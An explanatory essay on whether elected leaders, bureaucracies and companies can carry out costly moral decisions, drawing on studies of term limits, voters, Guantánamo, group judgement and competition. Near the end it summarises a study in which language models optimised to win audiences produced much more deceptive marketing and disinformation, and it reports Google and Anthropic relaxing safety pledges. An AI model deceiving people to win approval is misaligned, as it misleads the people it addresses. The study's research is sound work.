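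List and Sturm used 1,448 yearly observations from 48 states between 1970 and 2000, and controlled for lasting differences between states. In the eight states with the highest membership of environmental groups, governors in their final term spent about 6% less on parks, forests, wildlife and other natural resources than governors who could run again. In the other states, final-term governors spent about 4% more. The differences were about 20% and 9% where elections were close, and disappeared where the governor had won roughly 65–70% of the vote.

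This fits the model well. Governors in the green states had apparently been spending more than they wanted to, and governors elsewhere less. But average spending was only $27 a person in early-1980s prices, under 2% of state spending. Politicians can please an organised minority on such an issue because it costs everyone else so little. In Britain, religious voters who opposed slavery had a similar influence on a much more expensive policy.

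Governors who no longer need votes do not necessarily do more good. Fredriksson, Wang and Mamun (2011), in *Are Politicians Office or Policy Motivated?*, compared Democratic and Republican governors over the same period, using close elections to separate the effect of the governor's party from that of the state's voters. While they could run again, governors of both parties increased environmental spending at about the same rate. In their final terms, spending grew 4–9 percentage points more slowly under Democrats than under Republicans. Private companies seem to have responded to this change. According to *Electoral Incentives and Firm Behavior* (2016), power plants spent less on controlling water pollution when a Democratic governor was in a final term, and pollution rose.

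Besides being freer to act on principle, final-term governors differ from new ones in competence and effort. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, point out that voters tend to remove incompetent governors, so those who last are likely to be better at the job. But governors who cannot run again have less reason to work hard. To separate the two effects, Alt and colleagues compared governors who had served equally long but differed in whether they could run again. State legislators also sponsor fewer bills and miss more votes in their last term, so a leader who is free to act on a moral conclusion may put less effort into it.

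Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a two-term limit can leave voters better off by making office less valuable to leaders. Leaders then have less to gain from hiding their preferences, so they act on them more openly, and voters can tell which leaders to remove.

### Whether voters change politicians' positions

Members of Congress seem to follow their own views more than voters' wishes. In *How Do Senators Vote?*, Levitt (1996) estimated that US senators give voters' preferences about a quarter of the weight in deciding roll-call votes. The national party had some influence, but the senator's own ideology mattered most. This would explain why two senators from the same state often vote very differently.

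Voters could push politicians towards the centre, or they could merely choose between two fixed positions. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, tested this with 915 races for the US House of Representatives between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat won between 48% and 52% of the vote. Luck largely decides such races, so the districts that Democrats barely won should resemble those they barely lost. But winning raised a party's chance of winning the next election by 48 percentage points. If fear of losing had been keeping Democrats near the centre, this advantage should have let them vote further to the left in the House.

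Lee and colleagues scored voting records from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most liberal. After the next election, representatives from districts that Democrats had barely won scored 21.2 points higher than those from districts they had barely lost. The districts Democrats had barely won were 48 percentage points more likely to have a Democratic representative after that election. Because the gap between the two parties was 47.6 points, this alone would produce a difference of about 23 points (0.48 × 47.6). That accounts for the whole difference, so there is no sign that greater electoral security changed anyone's position.

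Button repeated Lee and colleagues' analysis with newer statistical methods in *A Replication of 'Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?'*. He got the same results, according to FORRT's *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, an entry in a database of replications. But *How Do Voters Matter?*, a study of changes to district boundaries since the 1990s, found that individual representatives voted further to the left when their districts gained Democrats. Both findings could be right, because Lee and colleagues studied what happens when a seat becomes safer but its voters stay the same, whereas new boundaries change the voters.

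Referendums allow a more direct comparison because they record voters' views on the exact law their representative voted on. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) matched 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws in ten states with later referendum results in their districts. The legislators agreed with the majority in their district 66% of the time. When their ideology conflicted with the majority's view, they followed their ideology 72% of the time. Close elections, term limits and media attention made no reliable difference. Opponents had forced a referendum on all these laws, so legislators probably agree with their voters more often on other laws.

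Elections may therefore restrain leaders more by determining who takes office than by making them fear defeat. A candidate who openly wanted to give most of the country's surplus to foreigners might never become president, but a president who came to that view in office might have more freedom to act on it than she expects. Evidence from legislators is a limited guide, though, because they vote on hundreds of bills, most of which the public never hears about, while a $500 billion gift could dominate the next campaign.

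### Voters' rewards for relief and prevention

Even popular spending may win no votes if its benefits are hard to see. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. When the government raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points. On average, the party gained one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals.

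Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, won no votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. The government spent almost 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the opposite. They also asked people to judge imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. A 2023 survey also found that people put prevention first. Voters approved nine of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums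 on all subjects.

The two studies can be reconciled, because Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had done, while real voters may never learn who paid for a flood wall, especially if it works. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. A leader decides based on the d she expects. A president who believes a gift would lose her 20 percentage points will refuse it, even if she would really lose only five.

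### Abolishing the death penalty against public opinion

Some leaders have defied a clear majority and kept their jobs. Britain's Parliament suspended hanging for murder in 1965 and abolished it permanently in 1969, although polls showed that most people wanted to keep the penalty. In 1966, Sydney Silverman, the Labour MP who had introduced the bill, faced an uncle of one of the children killed in the Moors murders, who campaigned for the return of hanging and won more than 5,000 votes. Silverman kept his seat, and Labour increased its majority nationally. In 1986, about three-quarters of British people still supported the death penalty for some crimes, and support did not fall below half until 2014.

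In France, François Mitterrand said on television in March 1981 that he opposed the death penalty, knowing that most voters disagreed. He won the presidency two months later. When the National Assembly voted for abolition that September, by 363 to 117, a poll found that 62% of people wanted to keep the death penalty. Mitterrand's party lost its parliamentary majority in 1986, but shortly before the election France had ratified a European protocol against the death penalty, which made abolition harder to reverse. Mitterrand won a second term in 1988.

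Few voters seem to have chosen a party on the death penalty alone. Jacques Chirac, one of the main opposition leaders in France, also voted to abolish it, so voters angry about abolition had less reason to prefer him to Mitterrand. Abolition cost the state little money, unlike a very large gift to foreigners. These cases are famous partly because the leaders succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how often leaders who take such risks succeed.

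### People and animals without a vote

A president who spends the surplus on foreigners, future generations or animals gets no votes from those she helps. She could lose as many votes for a programme that gave them $15 of benefit for every dollar spent as for one that wasted the money, unless enough voters cared about the difference.

Voters sometimes act for those who cannot vote. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved minimum space requirements for hens, pigs and calves. But in 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming. Voters may also care about their grandchildren, though that is weak evidence that they care about strangers a thousand years from now.

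If some AI systems have interests that matter morally, they will also depend on human voters. Unlike animals and future people, they might be able to argue their own case. But giving them the vote would be difficult because a company could make a million copies of a system just before an election.

### Commissioners and citizens' assemblies

Several countries have appointed officials to speak for future generations. Israel's parliament created a commissioner in 2001 who could examine bills and ask for time to comment on them, which could delay a vote. It did not appoint a successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, but within four years it reduced the post to a deputy in a general ombudsman's office.

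Wales has had a future generations commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations, but cannot block anything. In 2019 the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a motorway costing more than £1 billion that the commissioner had opposed and a planning inspector had supported. Drakeford cited cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much the commissioner's advice mattered.

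Ordinary people may also give more weight to the future when someone is assigned to represent future generations. In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, the economist Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues asked groups of three to choose between a larger payment for themselves and an option that left more for later groups. About 28% of groups without a representative for later groups chose to leave more, compared with 60% of groups in which one member was told to play that role. The experiment involved small stakes and no elections.

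Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a question and make recommendations, can make it safer for politicians to make an unpopular decision. Irish governments had avoided reforming a strict abortion ban for decades. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended much wider access, and the following year 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution. Public opinion was already moving that way, so the assembly may have shown politicians that the risk was lower than they feared, without changing many voters' minds.

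Politicians can also ignore a citizens' assembly. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French assembly on climate change "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. The assembly's members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

### Whether wealth would make voters more generous

The country imagined earlier, with ten million citizens and $100 trillion, could give away $500 billion at a cost of $50,000 per citizen, or 0.5% of each person's $10 million share. If voters judged the gift by how much it changed their lives, very few would vote against the president because of it.

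But voters may judge their wealth by comparing it with other people's. In Sara Solnick and David Hemenway's small survey at Harvard, published in 1998, about half of the participants would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. This attitude need not hurt the president, because if everyone gives up 0.5%, each voter stays as rich as before relative to the neighbours. It would hurt her if she proposed to give away most of the country's wealth and voters wanted to stay far ahead of foreigners.

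An opponent could also promise to cancel the gift and send every citizen $50,000 instead, and Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that voters reward direct payments. At $27,000 a vote, the $500 billion would buy about 18 million votes, more than the country's population of ten million. The real price would be much higher, because each extra dollar of relief won fewer votes than the last and millionaires would presumably be harder to win over with money, but the opponent would still have a great deal to promise.

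Voters have sometimes paid for other people's safety. Healy and Malhotra mention that 67% of voters in Los Angeles County supported a $4.1 billion bond issue for flood control in 2006, although most of the money would go to other parts of California. But the people it protected were fellow Californians, and Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans the year before.

Wealth could make voters more tolerant of generosity, but it could also make leaders more reluctant to risk losing office, because control of a $100 trillion treasury would be a much bigger prize. If d fell from 0.2 to 0.1 but R rose from 100 to 300, the president would make the gift only if it was worth more than 30 points to her, up from 20.

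## What happens to a decision inside a large organisation

When a president accepts the electoral risk and orders the gift of medicine, officials have to choose suppliers, write contracts, hire nurses and negotiate with foreign health ministries, and each may depart slightly from what she meant. Some of this agency loss comes from officials who disagree with her, but a lot comes from officials who agree but are busy or follow the procedures they already know. A purchasing office might buy from a company it has used for twenty years because the paperwork is always in order, even though the drugs will arrive after the rainy season. If her instructions passed through six levels of management and lost a tenth of their content at each, about 53% of that content would reach the clinics.

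### Routines, budgets and staff who stay

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that much of what governments do is the routine output of large organisations, which leaders can disturb but not fully control. On 4 October 1962, a committee of American officials who suspected there were Soviet missiles in western Cuba decided to send a U-2 spy plane to look. The State Department then pressed for less risky methods, the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilot should fly, and the flight that found the missiles did not take place until 14 October.

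During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy considered a small air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force already had plans for dealing with Fidel Castro, and it proposed a much larger attack that included airports and storage depots. Its commander would not guarantee more than 90% effectiveness, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Leaders mostly have to choose among things their organisations already know how to do. A government that has never run a hospital abroad cannot open a thousand of them next year, even if its president is convinced that it should.

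In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) argue that Allison's assumptions are unclear and that several of his claims about organisations do not follow logically. Allison's examples are more useful than his theory. Bendor and Hammond also point out that coordinating many people is difficult even when they all want the same thing.

Some of the rigidity comes from legislators. In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, an excerpt from his book *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson compares a motor vehicle registry in Massachusetts with a nearby McDonald's. McDonald's had far more rules, including one for the thickness of its french fries, but its customers got much better service. Wilson argues that this is because government managers cannot keep what they save, cannot hire, fire and buy as they see fit, and must pursue goals that other people set. Most American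 agencies have to return unspent money to the Treasury at the end of September, so they gain little by saving. If the manager of the malaria programme finds an excellent supplier of bed nets, she will probably have to invite new bids before using it again.

Most of the budget is also committed before a leader arrives. In 2024 almost three-quarters of American federal spending went on interest and on programmes, such as pensions and health insurance, that continue without an annual vote. Post-AGI revenue might at first be uncommitted, which would make the early years the best time to give it away. But agencies care about their share of spending as well as the amount they receive. Allison describes an outburst from the US Air Force over a budget that cut its share of defence spending while raising its funding by about 4%.

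Career staff can also outlast a leader. An American president appoints about 4,000 people to run a civilian workforce of about two million, and an official who dislikes a new programme may only have to wait for the next election. Their power to resist is limited, though. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled 83% of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency, in about six weeks, over the objections of many of its staff. Ending an aid programme is much easier for a leader than building one, because stopping payments requires far fewer people to cooperate than delivering medicine does.

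### Who has to agree

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. A new American law needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers if the president vetoes it. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players or they want very different things.

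Suppose a country spends $10 billion a year on aid. The president wants $500 billion, the lower house $100 billion and the upper house $30 billion, and each prefers whichever of two figures is closer to its own. The upper house will accept anything below $50 billion, because $50 billion is as far above its ideal as $10 billion is below it, so the president gets less than a tenth of what she wants. Persuading the lower house to want $400 billion would not help her, because the upper house would still set the limit. In Tsebelis's terms, the other two "absorb" the lower house, because its position lies between theirs.

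Tsebelis argues that officials and judges are more independent when there are many veto players. Suppose a vague law let the aid agency choose the amount, and it chose $200 billion. The president would want more and the upper house less, so they could not agree on a law to correct it. An agency head with strong moral views could then have more freedom than the president. Once the gift became law, veto players would also protect it from a hostile successor, although the cuts to USAID show that a government can stop spending money before it changes the law.

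### Seventy agreements in Oakland

A programme that needs too many separate agreements can fail even when nobody objects. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published 1973) examines a federal plan to create jobs for minorities in Oakland, California. The government would pay for projects including an aircraft hangar and a port terminal, and the businesses that used them would hire local people. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, the money was available, local leaders seemed willing and there was little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened.

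Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements that the programme needed. If each has an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is

p⁷⁰

At 99% each, this is about 49%. At 95% each, it is under 3%.

Critics have objected that real agreements are neither independent nor one-off. An official who is refused can come back with a better offer. If each attempt at an agreement has a 95% chance and officials can try a second time after a refusal, the chance of overall success rises from under 3% to about 84%. Officials can also bundle the 70 agreements into ten packages of seven. If each package has a 95% chance, the programme has a 60% chance of success. Once a mayor and a large employer have signed, others may sign too because they don't want to be left out.

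These are good reasons to reject the 3% figure, but persistence takes time. Even with no second attempts, seventy agreements reached one after another, at a month each, would take almost six years, longer than most leaders' terms. Asking again also works better on someone who was busy than on someone who thinks the project is wrong. And if agreements depend on one another, a single scandal can undo many of them.

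### The order to close Guantánamo

The United States has held men at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, since January 2002, most of them without charge. Closing the prison looked realistic in 2009. George W. Bush had said he would like to close it, and both candidates to succeed him had promised to. The prison still held about 240 men when Obama took office. Two days later, on 22 January, he ordered officials to close it within a year (Obama, 2009, *Executive Order 13492*).

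Obama had not decided where the Guantánamo detainees would go. He ordered six senior officials to have every case reviewed, told the State Department to negotiate with other countries, and made the plan "subject to the availability of appropriations". Reviewers first had to gather files that were scattered across the government. By January 2010 they had approved 126 men for transfer and chosen 36 for prosecution. They wanted to keep holding 48 others without trial, and 30 Yemenis at least until Yemen was safer. Some critics of the prison objected that moving the 48 to a cell in Illinois would continue the injustice of holding them without trial.

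In May 2009 the Senate voted 90–6 to refuse the $80 million Obama wanted to close the Guantanamo detention centre. Congress then barred the release of detainees inside the United States, and from 2011 it banned the use of military funds to bring them there even for trial. Congress also required the government to put most former detainees on the No Fly List, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Guantanamo Detention Center* (2011). Before detainees could be transferred to other countries, the defence secretary had to certify that they were unlikely to become a threat. Obama objected to the restrictions each time he signed them into law, according to the service's *Closing the Guantanamo Detention Center*.

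Foreign governments could refuse to take Guantánamo detainees too, and many asked why they should accept men whom the United States would not. Seventeen of the detainees were Uighurs, whom the government no longer considered enemies but could not send home to China, where they might face torture. The White House planned to settle a few in Virginia, then dropped the idea after members of Congress protested. The last three Uighurs left for Slovakia at the end of 2013. Obama himself stopped transfers to Yemen in January 2010, after a man trained there tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. This kept dozens of men in detention whom his own reviewers had approved for transfer.

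The courts helped at first. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that detainees could challenge their detention, and lower judges ordered a number of releases. But an appeals court held that judges could not order the government to release men into the United States, and it later told judges to give more weight to the government's evidence. In 2010 a judge ordered the release of Adnan Latif, a Yemeni. Obama's Justice Department appealed and won. Latif killed himself in 2012, one of nine men who have died in custody there, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Faces of Guantánamo* (2026).

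Pentagon officials also caused delays. Reuters reported in 2015 that a foreign delegation had been willing to consider taking Tariq Ba Odah, a hunger striker who weighed 74 pounds, but asked for his medical records first. Pentagon officials refused to release them, citing his privacy, and the delegation cancelled its visit. Ba Odah left for Saudi Arabia in 2016.

| Date | Men held | What had happened |
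|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | about 240 | Obama orders closure |
| January 2010 | nearly 200 | The deadline passes |
| January 2011 | 173 | Congress tightens the rules on transfers |
| December 2013 | 155 | Congress eases the rules |
| September 2016 | 61 | Reviewers finish a new round of hearings |
| January 2017 | 41 | Obama leaves office |
| January 2021 | 40 | Trump's first term ends |
| January 2025 | 15 | Biden leaves office |
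| September 2026 | 15 | Nobody has left since |

Only 18 men left Guantánamo between January 2011 and December 2013, but more than 100 left in the next three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Wartime Detention Provisions in Recent Defense Authorization Legislation* (2016) describes how Congress relaxed the transfer rules, the administration then moved men out faster, and Congress later tightened the rules again. The relaxed rules were probably not the only cause of the increase. A mass hunger strike in 2013 had revived public interest, and Obama had appointed special envoys to find countries that would take the men.

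Donald Trump cancelled the order to close the Guantanamo Bay prison in 2018. His first administration made one transfer and Joe Biden's made 25, according to CovertAction Magazine. In October 2023 officials had a plane ready to take 11 Yemenis to Oman, but they called off the flight after Hamas attacked Israel, and the men waited another 15 months. Three of the 15 men still held at the prison are eligible for transfer, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here’s who’s left in Guantanamo Bay* (2026).

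Trump has had trouble with the opposite plan. In January 2025 he ordered officials to prepare the Guantanamo base to hold 30,000 migrants. CiberCuba's *Trump's immigration prison in Guantanamo is nearly empty* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the base had about 400 beds for migrants and was holding six, with 522 military personnel assigned to the operation.

### Telling inertia from lawful opposition

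One way to separate inertia from lawful opposition is to ask whether an obstacle would have remained if everyone with a legal right to decide had agreed. The scattered files would still have caused delay, and the dispute over Ba Odah's records might have too. Both are inertia, although an official who cites privacy may be quietly resisting a policy he has no authority to reject. The Senate's vote was lawful opposition. In a June 2009 Gallup poll, 65% of Americans opposed closing the prison and moving some of the detainees to the United States.

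Inertia matters most for the Guantánamo detainees whom reviewers had approved for transfer. In September 2016, 20 of the remaining 61 had approval to leave, according to The Intercept's *Who's Left at Guantánamo?* (2016). But faster paperwork could not have closed the prison, because the government wanted to keep dozens of other men in custody and Congress would not let it hold them anywhere in the United States. In November 2015, the White House would not rule out closing the prison by executive order if Congress refused to cooperate (The Washington Times, 2015), but Obama never tried this. If he held back in order to stay within the law, his failure to close the prison was partly an example of the restraint that the trustee argument recommends.

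The distinction also matters for reform. Faster paperwork would have helped the men whom every responsible official thought should go. But if Congress had lost its power to refuse, it could not have refused presidents with worse aims either. Removing the ability of staff to refuse wrongful orders carries the same risk, which a later section discusses in connection with AI.

### When the group has no consistent view

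Most American leaders said they wanted the prison closed, but rejected nearly every way of closing it. A group can hold contradictory views like this even if each member is consistent. Suppose a council of three controls a public fund and agrees to make a large foreign gift only if citizens already have enough and the money would also do more good abroad.

| | Citizens have enough | More good abroad | Make the gift |
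|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of a group can accept each of two premises while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If three members each decided each premise by tossing a coin, the dilemma would arise about 9% of the time, and for very large groups the figure would approach 25%. Real people don't form their views at random, so these figures only show that the problem need not be rare.

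List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that changing how votes are counted would not solve the problem. No method can meet four conditions at once: working for any consistent views the members hold, counting every member equally, treating every proposition by the same rule, and always producing a complete and consistent set of answers.

The council shows why. If the method treats all members alike and all propositions alike, only the number of supporters can matter. Suppose two supporters suffice. The council then accepts both premises, so it must also accept the gift, which has one supporter. One supporter must therefore suffice too, so the council must also accept that citizens do not have enough, which only Carla believes, and it contradicts itself. Suppose instead that two supporters do not suffice. The council then rejects "citizens have enough" and must accept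 the opposite, on Carla's support alone. One supporter again suffices, so the council must also accept the gift, which requires citizens to have enough, and it contradicts itself again.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. It could let one person decide everything, or leave some questions unanswered. Its members' views may also happen to fit a pattern that avoids the problem. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority voting is consistent if the members can be arranged in a single line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. Discussion might bring a council closer to this pattern without making everyone agree.

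Another solution is premise-based voting, in which members vote only on the premises and the group accepts whatever follows. The council would then make the gift and could give coherent reasons for it, but two of its three members would think it was a mistake. If there were a third premise, that officials can deliver the medicine honestly, and each member rejected a different premise, every premise would pass by two votes to one and the council would make a gift that all three members oppose.

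Premise-based voting also rewards dishonesty. Ben could stop the original gift by pretending to think that citizens do not have enough. And whoever chooses the premises has a lot of influence over the result.

The council could vote on the gift and refuse it, but it would then have no shared reason for refusing. If the citizens then asked for larger payments because they did not have enough, a majority of the council would disagree with them. List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can act as a single agent over time only if its judgements fit together, which sometimes means departing from what most members think. An institution could therefore reach a moral conclusion that few of its own people believe, and would then have to rely on those people to carry it out.

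### What money can and cannot buy

A very rich government could hire more reviewers, negotiators and nurses, run several attempts at once and replace an old computer system without waiting for next year's budget. AI staff might shorten many delays further. But extra people need to coordinate, so a programme with ten times the staff may need more than 70 agreements.

Money can also compensate people who would lose from a decision. If the upper house objects to the malaria programme because it wants the money for hospitals at home, the president could pay for both. Money can persuade other countries too. When Palau agreed to take some of the Uighurs in 2009, the United States was negotiating an aid package reportedly worth up to $200 million, although both governments denied a connection. But paying people to withdraw their objections gives others a reason to object.

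Compensation works less well on people who think a policy is wrong or dangerous. More money also will not make a council's views consistent or give a president authority that the legislature has withheld. By 2018 the United States was spending more than $540 million a year on the prison at Guantánamo, or about $13 million for each man held there, after the Senate had refused to spend $80 million on closing it.

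## Whether competition removes firms and states that keep costly moral commitments

Even if officials deliver the medicine as the president intended, voters forgive her and no foreign army threatens the country, it could still fall behind countries that kept their money. After a few generations, it might own so little of the world that its generosity would hardly matter. Companies face the same pressure, and they can also go bankrupt.

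### How selection works without anyone intending it

The economist Armen Alchian described this process in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) to explain why surviving firms look as if they maximise profits, even though managers cannot know in advance which choices will be most profitable. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one road. Someone who knows which road has the stations can predict where the traffic will be without knowing the travellers' plans, because those on the other roads will run out of fuel. Similarly, firms that make a profit, whether through skill or luck, survive and grow, and other firms copy them.

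Generous companies could therefore disappear from an industry even if nobody in it objects to generosity. But in Alchian's account, a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible profit, so a generous company with inefficient rivals could last a long time. Competition can also remove bad commitments. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker argued that employers who pay more to avoid hiring black workers should lose ground to employers who don't.

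### How quickly a generous company falls behind

Take two companies of equal size that each earn 10% a year on their capital. One reinvests all its profits. The other gives away 5% of its profits every year and reinvests the rest, so it grows at 9.5%. After t years, the generous company's share of their combined capital is

1.095ᵗ / (1.10ᵗ + 1.095ᵗ)

After 100 years, the company's share is about 39%. If AGI raised the return on capital to 100% a year and the company still gave away 5% of its profits, the two growth rates would be 100% and 95%. The company's share would then reach 39% in 18 years and about 7% after a century.

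A company can grow while its share falls. In the slower economy, the generous company ends the century about 8,700 times as large as it began, and has given away about 460 times its original capital. If its aim is to cure disease, it has done very well. Its share matters more if it needs to be ahead, for example to set safety standards for its industry or outbid rivals for scarce computer chips.

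A single gift sets a company back much less than a permanent policy does, because the company loses ground only once if it then grows as fast as its rival.

The calculation assumes that both companies earn the same return, reinvest whatever they don't give away and never change their policies. Other assumptions lead to very different results:

| Circumstances, with a 10% return unless stated | Generous company's share after 100 years |
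|---|---|
| It gives away 5% of profits | 39% |
| It gives away 50% of profits | 1% |
| It gives away 5%, but better staff raise its return to 11% | 60% |
| It gives away 5%, and a law makes its rival do the same | 50% |
| It gives away 5%, and its rival's owners spend 40% of their profits on themselves | 96% |

The last row shows how much patient owners can achieve. Charitable foundations control the Danish companies Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, which are both more than a century old. These examples show that a company can survive under a charitable owner, but because both are famous survivors, they are not evidence of how often such companies last.

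A company with monopoly profits may also earn more than it can usefully reinvest. In 2024 Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion and spent about $62 billion buying back its own shares. It could have given that $62 billion away without slowing its growth. Its shareholders would have objected, so the obstacle would have been their authority over the company rather than competition.

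### Evidence on competition and conduct

Competition can change how people behave as well as which firms survive. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer gives the example of a factory that hires children for low wages and cuts its prices. A rival owner who hates child labour must then hire children too, or lose customers. Shleifer argues that competition has similar effects on bribery, executives' pay, misleading accounts and universities' commercial activities. People often blame greed, he says, for conduct that competition encourages.

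Shleifer was more hopeful about the long run. He argued that competition makes societies richer, and that richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct and better able to enforce laws against unethical conduct. A ban on child labour, for instance, lets a factory owner who dislikes using it stop without losing customers to competitors. His article offers examples and a simple theory, so it does not establish how large these effects are.

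In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Christoph Huber and colleagues tried to measure how competition affects individuals' moral behaviour. They invited research teams to design experiments, picked 45 of the 95 designs at random and assigned 18,123 people to them. On average, competition made people behave slightly less morally, by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person facing competition would behave worse than a random person not facing it about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The results varied a lot between designs, so any single experiment could easily give a misleading result.

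The effect is small, but participants who behaved less morally could not take over the others' resources and play again. Where that is possible, a slight difference in conduct could still produce a large difference in ownership over a century. The results are therefore better evidence against the idea that competition quickly corrupts people than against the idea that it gradually shifts resources to the less moral.

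In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou applied repeated selection to AI. Two small language models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and another language model played the audience and chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained the two writing models to produce more of what had won.

In the main results, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in attention on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though El and Zou had told the models to stick to the truth, and as with Alchian's travellers, nobody needed to intend the result.

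The audiences were simulated, though, and human customers can find out about a lie, complain and buy from someone else. The percentages are also relative increases, so disinformation must have appeared in fewer than 35% of the posts before it rose by 188.6%.

### Whether states die

Waltz applied the economists' idea to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states which do not protect themselves, or do so less well than others, will suffer, and that the rest will copy the successful ones. On this view, a government that spent its defence budget on foreign hospitals would either change its policy or suffer in a way that deterred other states from doing the same.

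But Waltz acknowledged that states die much less often than firms, and they now die even less often than they used to. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that about half the countries that existed in 1816 no longer do, but that very few have disappeared through conquest since 1945. She attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest, which the United States did much to support. For example, when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition restored Kuwait's independence within months. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a much more serious challenge to the norm.

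Fazal also found that states between two rivals were especially likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. A state's location may therefore have mattered more than its moral commitments. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and still exists, though it has been able to rely on the United States.

If conquest stays rare, a generous state risks losing influence but not its existence. Its government would still have reason to worry about losing influence because of the security dilemma. But a state that can survive with a smaller share of the world's wealth has more time to act on a moral conclusion than a company with creditors who want repayment soon.

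### Pledges that Google and Anthropic changed

AI companies often cite competition when they give up a commitment. In 2018 Google employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts that Google did not renew the contract and promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. The weapons pledge covered technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", according to Data Center Dynamics.

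Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, described a "global competition" for leadership in AI, according to Fortune (2025). They also wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with the same values should work together.

Competition does not seem to have forced Google to drop the pledge. In 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion military cloud contract, partly because the work might conflict with its principles. Over its possible ten-year term, the contract was worth about $1 billion a year to a company with revenue of $137 billion. By 2024 Alphabet's revenue had grown to $350 billion. Google could easily afford the pledge, and its leaders may have changed their minds about working with the military. They may also have wanted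 good relations with the new Trump administration.

Anthropic dropped a promise that could have been much more expensive to keep. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safety measures it would need before training or releasing more capable models. As PC Gamer quotes it, the original policy "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update to the policy so far.

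Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it requires the company to publish regular risk reports. Time magazine reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, so it can continue if it is level with them or behind.

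Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy was never a true commitment device, though many people had believed it was, because the company could rewrite it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant complains that Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic has largely given up firm barriers to releasing models and now relies on arguments that it considers reasonable.

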